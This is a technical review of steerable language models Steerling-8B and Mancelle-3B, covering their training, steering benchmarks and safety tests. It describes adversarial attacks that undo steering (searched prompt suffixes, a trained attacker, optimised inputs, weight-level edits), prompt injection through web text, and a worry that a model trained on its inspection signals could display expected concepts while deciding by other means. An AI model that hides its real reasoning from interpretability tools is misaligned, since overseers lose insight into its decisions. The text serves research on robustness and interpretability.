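Guide Labs pretrained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens, using 320 processors for three weeks. It then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens with more mathematics and code.

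On seven standard tests, the model averaged 51.6%. Six open models of similar size, mostly from 2023 and 2024, averaged 57.8%, with individual averages from 48.2% for Llama 2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. Guide Labs points out that these models took 2 to 16 times as much computing power to train.

That comparison is weak evidence of how much the concept layer itself lowers performance, because some of the gap may come from an unrelated mistake in the training schedule. Late in pretraining, the schedule hid about 80% of the tokens, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by roughly a quarter from its peak. Training on the last 150 billion tokens, with fewer hidden, raised the score from 29.8% to 46.4%.

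Pairs of smaller models, one with the layer and one without, give a better estimate of its effect on performance. Ismail and colleagues found that the average scores in each pair stayed close throughout training. Guide Labs later trained pairs over a wider range of compute and concluded that the layer lowers performance by the same small amount at every scale. It reports no 8-billion-parameter model without the layer, so the effect at that size is extrapolated.

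### Adding, combining and suppressing concepts

Guide Labs ran almost all of the published steering tests itself. In the technical report's method for adding a concept, the program does not edit the activations in the concept layer. It adds the concept's vector to the hidden states in earlier layers, at every position that is still hidden:

new hidden state = hidden state + γ × concept vector

The vector is first scaled to a length of 1. The strength γ differs between concepts so that the largest change to any word's score is always the same. Researchers steer ordinary models in much the same way, but they have to estimate a vector from the model's activations, whereas Steerling-8B already has one for each concept.

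To combine concepts, the program adds their vectors and scales the sum to a length of 1. Longer vectors get more weight. Unless the program raises γ to compensate, two unrelated vectors of equal length each get about 71% (1/√2) of the weight they would have alone, and four get 50% each.

Suppression has a side effect that the example above can illustrate. Removing "Gardening" lowers the score of "garden" from 2.8 to 0.4, but raises "lease" from 1.2 to 1.5, because the two vectors point in partly opposite directions. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. Its solution is to lower only the words that match the concept:

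new score = score − s × max(0, match)

The program combines this with a negative γ in the earlier layers.

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) demonstrates all three operations. Given the prompt "Things to know before you start: 1.", the model normally gives advice about installing software, and adding a concept changes the subject. Nguyen tested suppression on a prompt from a tenant whose landlord would not return a deposit. Without steering, the model suggested legal action, a lawyer and mediation, and the aim was to remove tenancy law from the answer. This task is harder because a relevant answer would normally include the suppressed concept, but it is only one example.

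Systematic results exist only for adding single concepts. For each of 100 concepts, Nguyen generated text from 20 prompts and used Mistral to rate it from 0 to 2. The average score for containing the concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while text quality fell 16%, from 1.633 to 1.371. Nguyen did not compare this with asking for the concept in the prompt.

### Steering compared with prompting

The technical report makes that comparison on 72 random concepts, using 128-token continuations of a fixed prompt. For the prompting baseline, Guide Labs put the concept's name and description before the prompt. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either average is low.

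| Model and method | Concept (0 to 2) | Quality (0 to 2) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After the last 150 billion tokens, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering put more of the concept into the text than prompting did, but the writing was much worse. Part of that gap in quality comes from the prompts. Without steering, the short fixed prompt produced text with a quality of only 1.108, so describing the concept in the prompt probably also gave the model something to write about. Steering lowered quality by 12% compared with the short fixed prompt alone.

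About a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, did not respond to steering at any strength. Adding their vectors to the earlier layers left their activations in the concept layer near zero. Guide Labs thinks this happened because the model was not pretrained with added vectors. The design allows this failure because one set of weights detects a concept and another holds its vector, and none of the four losses directly requires them to match.

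Guide Labs therefore trained the model to respond. It prepared about 400 million tokens in which labels apply to individual words, and went through them four times during the last part of training. The program added a concept's vector wherever its label applied, and two further losses rewarded the response:

loss = token loss − log(activation of the added concept) − log(total probability of words typical of the concept)

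In a shorter trial with 10 billion tokens, training without the steering exercises raised the harmonic mean from the pretrained model's 1.020 to 1.088, and adding the exercises raised it to 1.189. Better general training therefore accounts for part of the total gain. Adding the exercises hardly changed the scores on general tests.

The final model's steering score of 1.148 is slightly below the 1.156 that prompting achieved before the extra training. Guide Labs did not repeat the prompting test afterwards, and the model's general ability had improved a lot by then, so prompting might have improved too. The evidence does not show that steering works better overall than prompting.

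The harmonic mean of two averages can also hide failures in individual texts. If half of the texts scored 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and the other half scored the reverse, both averages and their harmonic mean would be 1, even though every text scored 0 on one measure. When Guide Labs calculated the harmonic mean for each text and then averaged the results, the final model scored 0.963.

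### Safety demonstrations

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) uses the concepts to prevent harmful answers. It applies two methods to prompts about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation from WildGuard, a safety dataset. One suppresses the concepts that were active while the model wrote a harmful answer. The other copies the activations for the sentence "I cannot help with that" and imposes them on the model's response to a harmful prompt.

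Together, these methods reduced the share of prompts that got harmful answers from 80% to 29%. Guide Labs reports a larger effect than from finetuning on 10,000 examples, but the finetuned model was a different model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama. One model may have been easier to make safe than the other, so the result does not establish that concept control works better than finetuning.

The second method also needs a way to decide when to apply it. A program that can recognize a harmful prompt could print a refusal without running the model. Guide Labs does not report how often the method blocks harmless requests, which would be the important figure. Suppressing particular concepts is the more useful idea, since the model could still answer the rest of a question, but the company does not report the effect of suppression separately.

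### Tests by others

Independent evidence is scarce. In *Can You See What's Inside?* (2026), Morishige, an engineer at the company Classmethod, describes trying the released model on a small workstation. Asked to continue a sentence about the most important thing when renting an apartment, the model wrote about location and nearby schools. When the weight on tenancy law was raised to 2, it wrote about unpaid rent and evictions. At a weight of 3 or more, the output collapsed into repeated tokens, and Morishige recommends weights of 1 to 1.5. Changing three concepts at once added only about 0.3 seconds.

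These trials were few and informal, but they agree with Guide Labs' finding that steering works at moderate strength and damages the writing at higher strength. Guide Labs had not yet published an index of the concepts, so Morishige had to identify them by checking which words each vector made more likely.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) used a stricter standard, testing whether changing a model's internal concepts can correct its mistakes. It replaced Steerling-8B's predicted activations with chosen values, tried other methods on Qwen 2.5 7B, and concluded that such methods cannot correct language model errors. This conclusion is compatible with the successful demonstrations, because making a text mention a subject is easier than making it correct.

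### Whether the labelled concepts do the work

Soon after the release, a forum post titled *Steerling-8B* objected that training internal features on labels is an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. The worry is that a model can learn to display the right concepts while making its decisions some other way. Its concept activations would then match the labels but give an observer little information about why the model wrote something.

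The architecture partly resolves this. The concept vectors are terms in the sum that produces every score, so changing an activation while the other terms stay fixed must change the output, whereas a classifier that only observes a model from outside has no effect on the model's output.

But the architecture does not force the model to rely on those concepts. Ismail and colleagues' original design had no correction, so everything had to pass through known or unknown concepts. Guide Labs then found that small models without a correction performed much worse, scoring about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compared with 36% for models with one. The released model therefore includes a correction, which makes its rebuilt state identical to the original hidden state when nobody intervenes.

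Suppose the known concepts add 2 points to a word's score, the unknown concepts add 4 and the correction adds 1, for a total of 7. If the model detected none of the known concepts, the correction would grow to 3 and the total would still be 7. The sum is exact for any set of concept vectors, even meaningless ones, so an exact sum is not evidence that the model uses the concepts.

Training does discourage the model from leaving everything to the correction. The program randomly drops part of it, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% afterwards, so the concepts have to carry useful information. Guide Labs measures the result by comparing the sizes of the three contributions to each score:

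share of the concepts = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |correction|)

The average was 87.6% in the final model, and the correction made up the remaining 12.4%. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' release announcement, reports that removing the correction from the trained model had only a small effect on several tests.

This measure ignores signs, so large contributions that cancel each other raise the concepts' share. For example, if the known concepts add 5 points, the unknown ones subtract 4 and the correction adds 1, the final score is 2. The correction provides half of that score, but the concepts' share is 90%. The measure also combines known and unknown concepts, although only the known ones were trained on labels.

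Morishige measured the shares of known (labelled) and unknown concepts separately for one sentence, "Python is a popular programming language". Known concepts accounted for only 7% to 18%, depending on the token, and unknown concepts for most of the rest. One sentence cannot establish an average, but the result suggests that known concepts may contribute only a small part even when the combined share is high.

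The unknown concepts can be meaningful. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports some that respond to British spelling, typing errors or the word "you" in six languages. Unknown concepts mostly scored 0.20 to 0.30 on a coherence measure calculated from the model's vectors, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for known concepts. Someone still has to work out what each unknown concept means after training, a task the labels were supposed to make unnecessary.

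There is better evidence that the known concepts roughly match their names. Guide Labs listed the words that each concept's vector makes most likely, and Mistral rated how well they fit the name, averaging 3.77 out of 5. In small models, the rating stayed near 2.6 when Guide Labs stopped substituting true labels early in training, and reached about 3.7 when it kept doing so half the time. The labels therefore shaped the vectors that affect the output as well as the classifier that detects concepts.

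A more direct test of the objection would be to remove only the known part, hold the unknown part and the correction fixed, and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. Guide Labs has published this kind of test only for the correction.

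## November 2026: tags fed through a separate encoder

Mancelle-3B, which Castillo and colleagues presented in November 2026, receives its tags through a separate input. An encoder reads the tags, and a decoder writes the text, using the encoder's output at every step. Most language models take instructions and data in a single stream of tokens, so they can treat a sentence on a web page as an instruction from the user. Mancelle's text stream has no tokens for tags, so nobody can write a tag into a prompt.

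Castillo's team also wanted users to be able to steer toward properties nobody had thought of before training, which CTRL's fixed codes did not allow. The team took its tags from the internal activations of an existing model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, whereas Guide Labs had a language model write labels.

### Features of one model as tags for another

As Gemma reads, it represents each token in its context as a long list of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites this list as a sum of a few active features out of many thousands:

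features = threshold(A × activations + a)

rebuilt activations = B × features + b

Training sets the matrices A and B and the vectors a and b. The threshold sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a minimum, which training also sets for each feature. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained such autoencoders for the whole Gemma 3 series, mainly with this loss:

loss = ‖activations − rebuilt activations‖² + λ × (2/T) × (number of active features − T)²

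The first term makes the features preserve what Gemma represents. The second keeps the number of active features near a target T. For Mancelle, Castillo's team used an autoencoder with 65,536 features on Gemma's layer 22, where T is about 50 active features per token.

The autoencoder learns its features without labels. A person or a language model then describes each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most. Some features have no clear meaning, and others have several.

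### From a document to 844 units

The pretraining text was 53.8 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. A program cut each document into chunks of 128 tokens, counted with Gemma's tokenizer, so a document of 280 tokens became chunks of 128, 128 and 24. A chunk could start in the middle of a sentence.

Gemma then reads each chunk alone, as if it were a complete document. This saves compute and ensures that the tags describe only that chunk, but, as with Atlas, the labeller cannot see the surrounding text.

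For every feature, the program keeps the highest activation at any token in the chunk. Here is an invented example from a chunk about a beekeeper:

| Feature | At "hives" | At "sold" | At "pounds" | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beekeeping | 9.0 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Insect colonies | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Retail prices | 0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Different tokens activate different features, so an average chunk has more than 1,000 active ones even though each token has only about 50. That is too many to use as input. The encoder compares every tag with every other, so the work grows with the square of their number, and this step alone would need over 16 times as much computing as it does for the chunk's text. The team therefore shortened the list in four steps:

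| Step | What remains | Active in an average chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 65,536 features | Over 1,000 |
| Filter by frequency and quality | 16,261 features | Not stated |
| Merge near-synonyms | 4,304 groups | Not stated |
| Join related groups | 1,714 groups | 423 |
| Select the most useful groups | 844 units | About 100 |

The filter drops features that are active in more than half of all chunks or in fewer than one in 100,000. It also drops features that the language model GPT-5.6 Luna judged inconsistent or low-level from their descriptions and strongest examples. The team inspected 150 features independently and agreed with about 80% of these judgments, so the list probably still contains some unclear features.

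The next two steps group features whose descriptions have similar meanings. In the example, "beekeeping" and "insect colonies" might end up in one group, which would take the higher of their values, 9.0. In the last step, an algorithm picks groups one at a time to cover as much of the corpus as possible while keeping at most 100 active per chunk. It reached 0.643 on the team's measure of coverage, only slightly better than the 0.613 reached by dropping the most common groups.

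The 844 units contain 7,208 of the original features, or 11%. Half of the units have five features or fewer, but one has 176. A unit counts as present when any of its features is active, so the largest units are probably vague. A subject whose features were dropped has no unit, so a user has to approximate it with other units. The list is far broader than CTRL's 50 or so domain codes, but it is still fixed before pretraining.

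### Which units the model gets to see

In training, the encoder receives only some of the units for each chunk. It gets between 1 and 48 present units and between 0 and 48 absent ones, and leaves out the rest. The program draws both numbers at random for every chunk:

number = minimum + (G mod (maximum − minimum + 1))

G comes from a geometric distribution with a mean of 12, so small numbers are more likely. "Mod" takes the remainder, so the result never exceeds the maximum. The formula gives an average of about 12 present and 11 absent units, but about 28% of chunks get four present units or fewer, and 13% get more than 24.

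Varying the number of tags during training prepares the model for users who set one tag or forty. With a fixed number, the model might work only when it receives exactly that many. Varying the number also teaches the model that a missing tag means "unknown". If the encoder always received every unit present in the chunk, the model could treat any omitted unit as absent, and a user who asked only for humor would also rule out every other subject.

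The present units are the strongest ones in the chunk. Raw activations are not comparable between units, so the program first converts each into a percentile of that unit's usual range. For example, a value of 6.0 for prices might be at the 95th percentile and 9.0 for insects only at the 70th, so prices would come first. The absent units are normally a random sample of the inactive ones. Most of these provide little information, because an average unit is absent from about 88% of chunks.

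### Text that can read the tags but not alter them

The encoder and decoder have 27 layers each and almost three billion parameters in total. Every unit has its own vector, and an absent unit gets that vector plus a second one that marks absence. In the encoder, tags can affect each other only if they belong to the same chunk.

In every decoder layer, each text position then reads the tags of its own chunk through cross-attention, which takes three steps:

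1. The position compares its current state with every tag and gets a match score for each.
2. It converts the scores into weights: weight of a tag = exp(score) / sum of exp(score) over the chunk's tags.
3. It adds up the tags' vectors according to these weights and includes the result in its own state.

Information flows only from the encoder to the decoder, so the encoder's output for a given set of tags stays the same however long or hostile the prompt is. When a control token is placed in the middle of a document instead, the model's representation of it depends on everything before it, and the token shares attention with all the preceding words. In cross-attention, the weights on the tags always add up to 1, however much text there is.

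The text still affects how the decoder uses the tags. Each position's own state determines which tags it attends to, and later layers can learn to discount the output of that attention. One-way attention prevents the text from changing the tags' encodings, but only training can make the decoder rely on them.

### Two losses and self-conditioning

Mancelle learns to predict both the next token and the units of the next chunk:

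loss = −average log p(token | earlier text, tags) + 0.1 × tag loss

tag loss = −average of [b log P + (1 − b) log(1 − P)]

In the second formula, b is 1 if a unit is active in the next chunk and 0 otherwise, and P is the model's estimated probability that the unit will be active. The average covers all 844 units, including those the encoder never receives. To calculate P, the model scores each unit at every position of the current chunk and uses the highest score.

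The second loss is necessary because a finished model has no next chunk to extract tags from and must supply its own through self-conditioning. After each chunk, the program draws the two numbers as in training, then marks the units with the highest estimates as present and those with the lowest as absent. The decoder writes the next chunk under these tags. A user steers by blending other values into them. At full strength, the user's tags completely replace the predicted ones.

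Predicted tags differ from the ones used in training. In training, the units tagged present are the strongest in the actual text. At inference time, they are the units most likely to occur at all, which probably favors common units over specific ones. The units tagged absent are the least likely to occur, so tagging them gives the decoder almost no information.

Castillo and colleagues compared the model's own predicted tags with true tags, which were extracted from the correct answers to test questions. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the final model scored 35.0% with its predicted tags and 38.0% with the true ones. An older version, finetuned without self-predicted tags, scored 92.2% with true tags. True tags leak the answer, so scores with them do not measure knowledge, but they show that tags can carry a lot of information and that the final model used much less of it. Finetuning on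 predicted tags may have taught the model to rely on tags less.

Self-conditioning also lets the prompt influence the tags indirectly. The text cannot change the encoder's output for a given set of tags, but the model predicts the next set of tags from the text. The team acknowledges that an attacker might exploit this, but expects that doing so would require access to the model's internals.

### Splicing

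To make the preceding text a poorer guide to the next chunk, the team spliced a random 15% of the chunk boundaries, 63.1 million out of 420.3 million. In this small example, a program cuts one document after its first chunk and another after its second, then swaps the continuations:

| Before splicing | After splicing |
|---|---|
| Bees 1, bees 2, bees 3 | Bees 1, castles 3 |
| Castles 1, castles 2, castles 3 | Castles 1, castles 2, bees 2, bees 3 |

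If a spliced document is too long for the model's context of 2,048 tokens, the program cuts off the end and makes that part a new document. At a rate of 15%, a document with eight chunks has a 68% chance of containing at least one splice (1 − 0.85⁷).

The program also chooses absent units differently at a splice. It compares the original next chunk with its replacement and marks as absent the units whose strength fell the most. After "bees 1", these would include insects and honey. Marking them absent gives the decoder evidence against subjects that the context had made likely, whereas a random absent unit would usually concern a subject that was already unlikely.

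Splicing gives the decoder millions of examples in which the preceding text suggests one subject but the next chunk is about another, which the tags correctly identify.

### How much a tag can lower the loss

Let C be the context, Y the next chunk and F its tags. The entropy H(Y|C) is the average loss of a perfect predictor that knows only the context, and H(Y|C,F) is its average loss when it also knows the tags. The team proves that a model which ignores the tags cannot get below the first value, and that the most it could gain by using them is the difference:

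I(Y;F|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,F)

This is the information the tags give about the chunk beyond what the context gives. Because mutual information is symmetric, it also equals H(F|C) − H(F|C,Y), so it cannot exceed H(F|C), the uncertainty about the tags given only the context.

For a tag with two values, of which one has probability p, this limit is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The result is in bits, and one bit equals 0.69 in a loss computed with natural logarithms. If the context makes both tag values equally likely, p is 0.5 and the tag can reduce the loss by up to 1 bit over the whole chunk. If the context already predicts the tag's value with 99% certainty, the limit is 0.08 bits.

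Splicing makes the context less reliable. Suppose the context suggests with 99% certainty that a unit will be present, and that the unit occurs in 12% of all chunks. With a 15% chance that the next chunk comes from a random document, the probability falls to:

0.85 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.12 = 0.86

The limit rises to almost 0.6 bits, about seven times as high. The actual saving can be much smaller, because part of the uncertainty about F comes from the random choice of units to show, and that choice carries no information about the text. Most of the saving probably comes near the start of a chunk, since each further word makes the subject clearer without the tags.

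This argument shows that training rewards the decoder for using the tags, but not how strongly the trained network will follow a tag that contradicts a long prompt.

The reward also disappears at inference time if the model predicts its own tags. The model computes them from the context, so they add no information and I(Y;F|C) is zero. Self-conditioning therefore cannot improve an ideal model's predictions. Its purpose is to keep the tag input in use so that a person can change the tags.

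Predicted features can still help a model learn. In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict, at each token, which sparse autoencoder features of a small GPT-2 model mattered most for the next token. Their model compresses its predictions into one vector and inserts it among its hidden states. The vector depends only on earlier text, so it adds no outside information. A 1.38-billion-parameter model nevertheless matched standard training using 21.5% fewer tokens. The saving in computation is smaller because the inserted vectors add processing for each token.

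The benefit must come from both learning to predict the features and the additional processing. In a smaller model, the prediction loss alone helped a little, inserting the vectors without that loss had little effect, and combining the two worked best. Tack and colleagues demonstrate steering only with examples. When they strengthened a feature for website addresses, the model completed a sentence about buying tickets with "Ticketmaster.com". Their model never received true features as input, so its training was less likely than Mancelle's to make the features override the text.

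### Training with and without splicing

The 12.2% gain in steerability described earlier came from comparing encoder-equipped models of about 400 million parameters pretrained with splicing to ones pretrained without it. Their scores on general tests hardly differed. The team also trained ordinary decoder-only models on both versions of the text, and splicing appeared to make them slightly harder to steer.

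That contrast supports the theory. If splicing helped just by making the training text more varied, it should have helped the ordinary models too. Those models had no tags to account for the sudden changes of subject, so splicing only added noise to their training text.

But the support is limited. The comparison uses existing training runs, with no repeats to show how much the results vary by chance. Removing splicing also removes the specially chosen absent units, which exist only at splices, so either could have caused the improvement. And splicing should prepare a model for conflict between tag and context, so the lack of any gain against adversarial prompts counts against the theory, unless the models were too small to show one, as the team suspects.

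The ablation did not test a more direct prediction of the theory, which is that a model trained on spliced text should lose more accuracy when it receives the wrong tags, particularly just after a splice. Measuring the loss with true tags and with tags from unrelated chunks would show how much each model relies on the tags. Training at several splicing rates would show whether 15% is a good choice.

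### Conversations steered in random directions

Pretraining on web pages does not teach a model to answer a question under a tag, so the team prepared finetuning data to teach this. They selected 137,001 instructions and gave each one three unrelated concepts from a list of 14,917. GPT-4.1-mini wrote a reply for each pairing of instruction and concept. Each reply had to be shaped by the concept from the first sentence, without naming it or changing a correct answer. In one example, the finished model was steered toward loans and mortgages and explained the price of Kobe beef in terms of market liquidity and credit risk.

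The concepts came from a different sparse autoencoder and were only writing assignments. The program extracted Mancelle's tags from the finished replies, as it had from web pages, but in chunks of 32 Gemma tokens, or about two sentences. It did not splice the conversations, but the mismatched concepts had an effect similar to splicing because, for example, nothing in a question about beef suggests an answer with many references to mortgages.

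That made the first tags of a steered reply impossible to predict, so the team switched off the tag loss for the reply's first chunk. Within the reply, the model could learn to predict that a mortgage theme would continue.

GPT-4.1-mini is older than the alternative, GPT-5.6 Luna, but the concepts affected the content of its replies more. In a pilot, two replies to the same instruction under different concepts shared 18.5% of their 32 strongest features when GPT-4.1-mini wrote them and 28.0% when GPT-5.6 Luna did. Replies written without any concept shared 52.4%.

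To check the answers, GPT-4.1-mini compared each steered reply with an unsteered one and flagged 12.2% for contradicting it. Removing these left 361,018 conversations, or 29% of the finetuning data. The median steered reply was 1,167 characters long, compared with 338 for unsteered replies, so the model may also have learned to write longer replies under certain tags.

### Steering from one sentence

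A user who wants text about "rental services" needs a value for each of the 844 units. The more expensive way to find these values starts with 144 short texts, half of which contain the concept. The program extracts the units from all of them and subtracts the averages:

target = average with the concept − average without it

The easier method needs only a one-sentence description. A small language model turns that sentence and each unit's description into vectors, and the program measures how similar the sentence's vector is to each unit's. Almost all of these similarities are positive, which would mark nearly every unit as present, so the program subtracts the median and rescales the results to run from −1 to 1.

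The values found this way barely resembled the targets calculated from example texts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A unit's description says what activates it, which may differ from what typically accompanies a concept in real text. The team added a small correction:

values = tanh(similarities + learned correction for the sentence)

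The correction has about 52,000 parameters. The team trained it once on targets for other concepts, so a new concept needs no examples or further training. The correction raised the similarity to 0.41 on concepts outside its training set. This similarity is a poor guide to steering, since the finished model scored 1.10 out of 2 for including the concept with the uncorrected values and 1.14 with the corrected ones.

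Sentence matching also handles negation badly. When the team described what a text should avoid, the model wrote more about that topic, because a sentence about avoiding loans still resembles the descriptions of financial units. Reversing the signs of the values worked better.

### What the labels cost

Gemma, a larger model than Mancelle, has to process every token that receives tags. Labelling still takes less compute per token than training, because it runs only Gemma's layers up to the 22nd and doesn't update any parameters. Labelling took 5% to 10% of Mancelle's compute budget. The labelled dataset is 2.7 terabytes compressed.

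The share was this low because the model went through the same text almost ten times, so each chunk had to be labelled only once and its tags could be reused on every pass. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text for an equally long training run without repetition would take around 50% of the computing needed for pretraining. Better engineering could save only part of this, because the labelling program already ran at about half of the processors' theoretical speed.

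Repeating the text limited the compute needed for labelling, but Castillo's team blames the repetition for slightly lower scores on general tests. A labeller that needs less compute might avoid this trade-off. A small model like Guide Labs' annotator could perhaps learn to predict the 844 units directly from a chunk, though it would add errors. The team does not report trying this.

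## November 2026: how well the separate-encoder model can be steered

To measure steering, Castillo and colleagues gave Mancelle-3B a question together with tags for an unrelated subject. In one example, the question asks which drawers to buy for clothes, and the tags are for rental services. A successful reply would recommend drawers and also mention renting. The published reply at full strength discusses dressers and console tables, contains the non-word "drawinger" and never mentions renting. Other samples are better, so the averages matter more than any single reply.

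### The test

The concepts come from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark that collects 500 short descriptions such as "terms related to connections in electrical circuits and network structures". Castillo's team took 100 of them, none of which had been used in training Mancelle, and combined each with ten everyday instructions. This gave 1,000 replies of up to 128 tokens for every method and strength. GPT-5.6 Luna rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 on each of concept, instruction-following and fluency.

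Unsteered replies still average almost 0.3 for the concept because some concepts, such as "proper nouns, particularly names and locations", are so broad that ordinary answers contain them.

Three people also rated 150 of the replies without knowing which method produced them. Their concept ratings matched the judge's 60% of the time and each other's 54% of the time. The judge was stricter on fluency, and people gave a 2 to 73 of the 126 replies it rated 1. Large differences in these scores are therefore credible, but differences of a tenth of a point mean little.

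### Prompting as the method to beat

The team compared Mancelle's tags with four kinds of post-hoc steering. They differ in what each new concept costs:

| Method | How it steers | Needed for each new concept |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Puts an instruction naming the concept before the question | A description |
| Difference of means | Adds a vector to the activations: the average for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it | 144 example texts |
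| Linear probe | Adds the direction that a simple classifier uses to separate the same two groups of texts | 144 example texts |
| LoRA | Finetunes a small set of extra weights | 72 example texts and a training run |
| Mancelle, tags from examples | Sets the tags to the difference between the two groups of texts | 144 example texts |
| Mancelle, tags from a description | Matches a sentence to the descriptions of the units | A description |

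Prompting needs the fewest resources of the four post-hoc methods and steers the most strongly. Wu and colleagues tested the methods on two Gemma models and combined the three ratings into a harmonic mean, on a scale from 0 to 2. Prompting scored 0.894, LoRA 0.615, difference of means 0.239 and sparse autoencoder features 0.165.

Later work has only partly changed this ranking. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that sparse autoencoder features come close to LoRA if a supervised procedure selects and labels them. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods and measured damage to knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. Some newer activation-editing methods put more of the concept into the text than prompting did, but always with more side effects. Castillo's team did not test these newer methods, so Mancelle's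 lead is only over fairly weak steering vectors.

The team compared Mancelle with three open models of similar size. Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B were each trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, over twenty times as many as Mancelle. Pythia-2.8B is a closer match, trained on 300 billion tokens to Mancelle's 500 billion. The team finetuned Pythia on Mancelle's conversations, except the steered ones.

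They also trained two more versions of Pythia on the steered conversations, with the concept written into the prompt, to measure the effect of the conversations alone. In one version, the concept was written as an instruction, and training used all 361,018 conversations. In the other, it was written as a list of up to four of Mancelle's own units with levels from 0 to 10, in the style of SteerLM, and training left out 7,735 conversations that had no suitable units.

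### Steering on ordinary prompts

The table shows each method at the strength that gave the highest concept score.

| Model and method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, tags from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| Mancelle-3B, tags from a description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Pythia, prompting | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia, LoRA | 0.89 | 1.85 | 1.17 |
| Pythia, difference of means | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
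| Pythia finetuned to follow steering instructions | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Pythia finetuned to follow lists of units | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Qwen, prompting | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| SmolLM3, prompting | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 |

The strongest steering came from Pythia, which was pretrained without tags and then finetuned to follow steering instructions. It beat Mancelle on all three ratings. Castillo and colleagues point out that the comparison favors Pythia, which received concepts in the same form in training and in the test. Mancelle had trained on tags extracted from the actual reply, but in the test its tags came from other texts or from a description. That explains some of the gap, but a developer who only wants strong steering on ordinary prompts would still do better with the finetuned Pythia.

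Mancelle's lead over prompted Qwen and SmolLM3 is within the margin of error, and its writing is clearly worse. Most of that quality gap exists without steering. Quality, measured as the harmonic mean of the instruction and fluency ratings, is 1.33 for unsteered Mancelle and 1.77 for unsteered Qwen, and full-strength steering lowers Mancelle's only to 1.19. Steering with vectors reduces quality far more. On Pythia, the smallest vector the team tried raised the concept score to 0.50 but lowered quality from 1.44 to 1.01, and doubling the vector's size lowered quality to 0.25.

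Mancelle's concept score does not rise evenly with the strength setting. At half strength it was 0.37, hardly above the unsteered 0.27. It rose to 0.57 at two thirds, 1.00 at five sixths and 1.31 at full strength.

### Steering against hostile text

The next three tests tried to remove the concept from the reply by adding something to the end of each instruction. They used 50 of the concepts, with each steering method at the strength that best balanced concept and fluency. In the first test, a language model proposed up to eight texts per concept, and a program kept those that lowered the concept score. In the second, a small language model learned by trial and error to write such texts. The third added four input vectors instead of words, and a program adjusted them using the model's weights. Users can't type these vectors, so this test shows roughly the most that a short added text could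 do.

| Model and method | Searched text: score kept | Trained attacker: concepts lost | Optimised inputs: score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, tags from examples | 92% (ends at 1.23) | 2 of 37 | 81% (ends at 1.06) |
| Mancelle-3B, tags from a description | 88% (1.02) | 1 of 33 | 81% (0.97) |
| Pythia finetuned on steering instructions | 85% (1.41) | 21 of 47 | 33% (0.56) |
| Pythia finetuned on lists of units | 73% (0.92) | 11 of 33 | 36% (0.44) |
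| Qwen, prompting | 26% (0.32) | 37 of 39 | 45% (0.56) |
| SmolLM3, prompting | 19% (0.24) | 36 of 38 | 34% (0.41) |

The middle column covers only concepts that a method had initially steered successfully. A concept counts as lost if its score fell by at least 0.5 while fluency fell by no more than that.

Prompting failed almost completely when searched text was added, with Qwen and SmolLM3 falling to about the score of an unsteered reply while their fluency went up. This is unsurprising because the prompt then contains two contradictory requests, and these models are good at following the later one. Mancelle could also be ignoring the added text because it is worse at following instructions, which would look like robust steering.

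The finetuned Pythia models help check that explanation because they are closer to Mancelle in ability. Against searched text, the version trained on instructions kept nearly as large a share of its score as Mancelle and still ended higher, at 1.41 to Mancelle's 1.23. Mancelle held up better against the stronger attacks. The trained attacker removed almost half of the instruction-trained version's concepts and hardly any of Mancelle's, although it did lower Mancelle's instruction rating from 1.80 to 1.67. With optimised inputs, Mancelle ended with about twice the concept score of either finetuned Pythia model. When those inputs were limited to mixtures of real tokens, Mancelle kept 91% of its score with tags from examples and 92% with tags from a description.

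Each of these tests uses one instruction and a reply of at most 128 tokens, about two chunks. They don't cover long conversations, where the accumulated text could counteract the tags much more strongly.

### Access to the model's internals

The results are much worse when an attacker can change the numbers inside the model. In Mancelle, every input token supplies 14 extra vectors that go directly into half of the decoder's layers. The other models have no such route, so the main test made the comparison fairer by deriving these vectors from the token's ordinary input vector. When the program could set them freely, Mancelle's concept score fell from 1.33 to 0.38. The lower score is more realistic for an attacker who has Mancelle's weights and wants to undo its steering.

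The team also subtracted a concept's direction from the activations about three quarters of the way through each model. To exclude cases where the text simply fell apart, they measured how much of the concept disappeared while the reply kept at least 80% of its fluency:

| Model and method | Concept removed, direction from averages | Concept removed, direction from a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, tags from examples | 39% | 15% |
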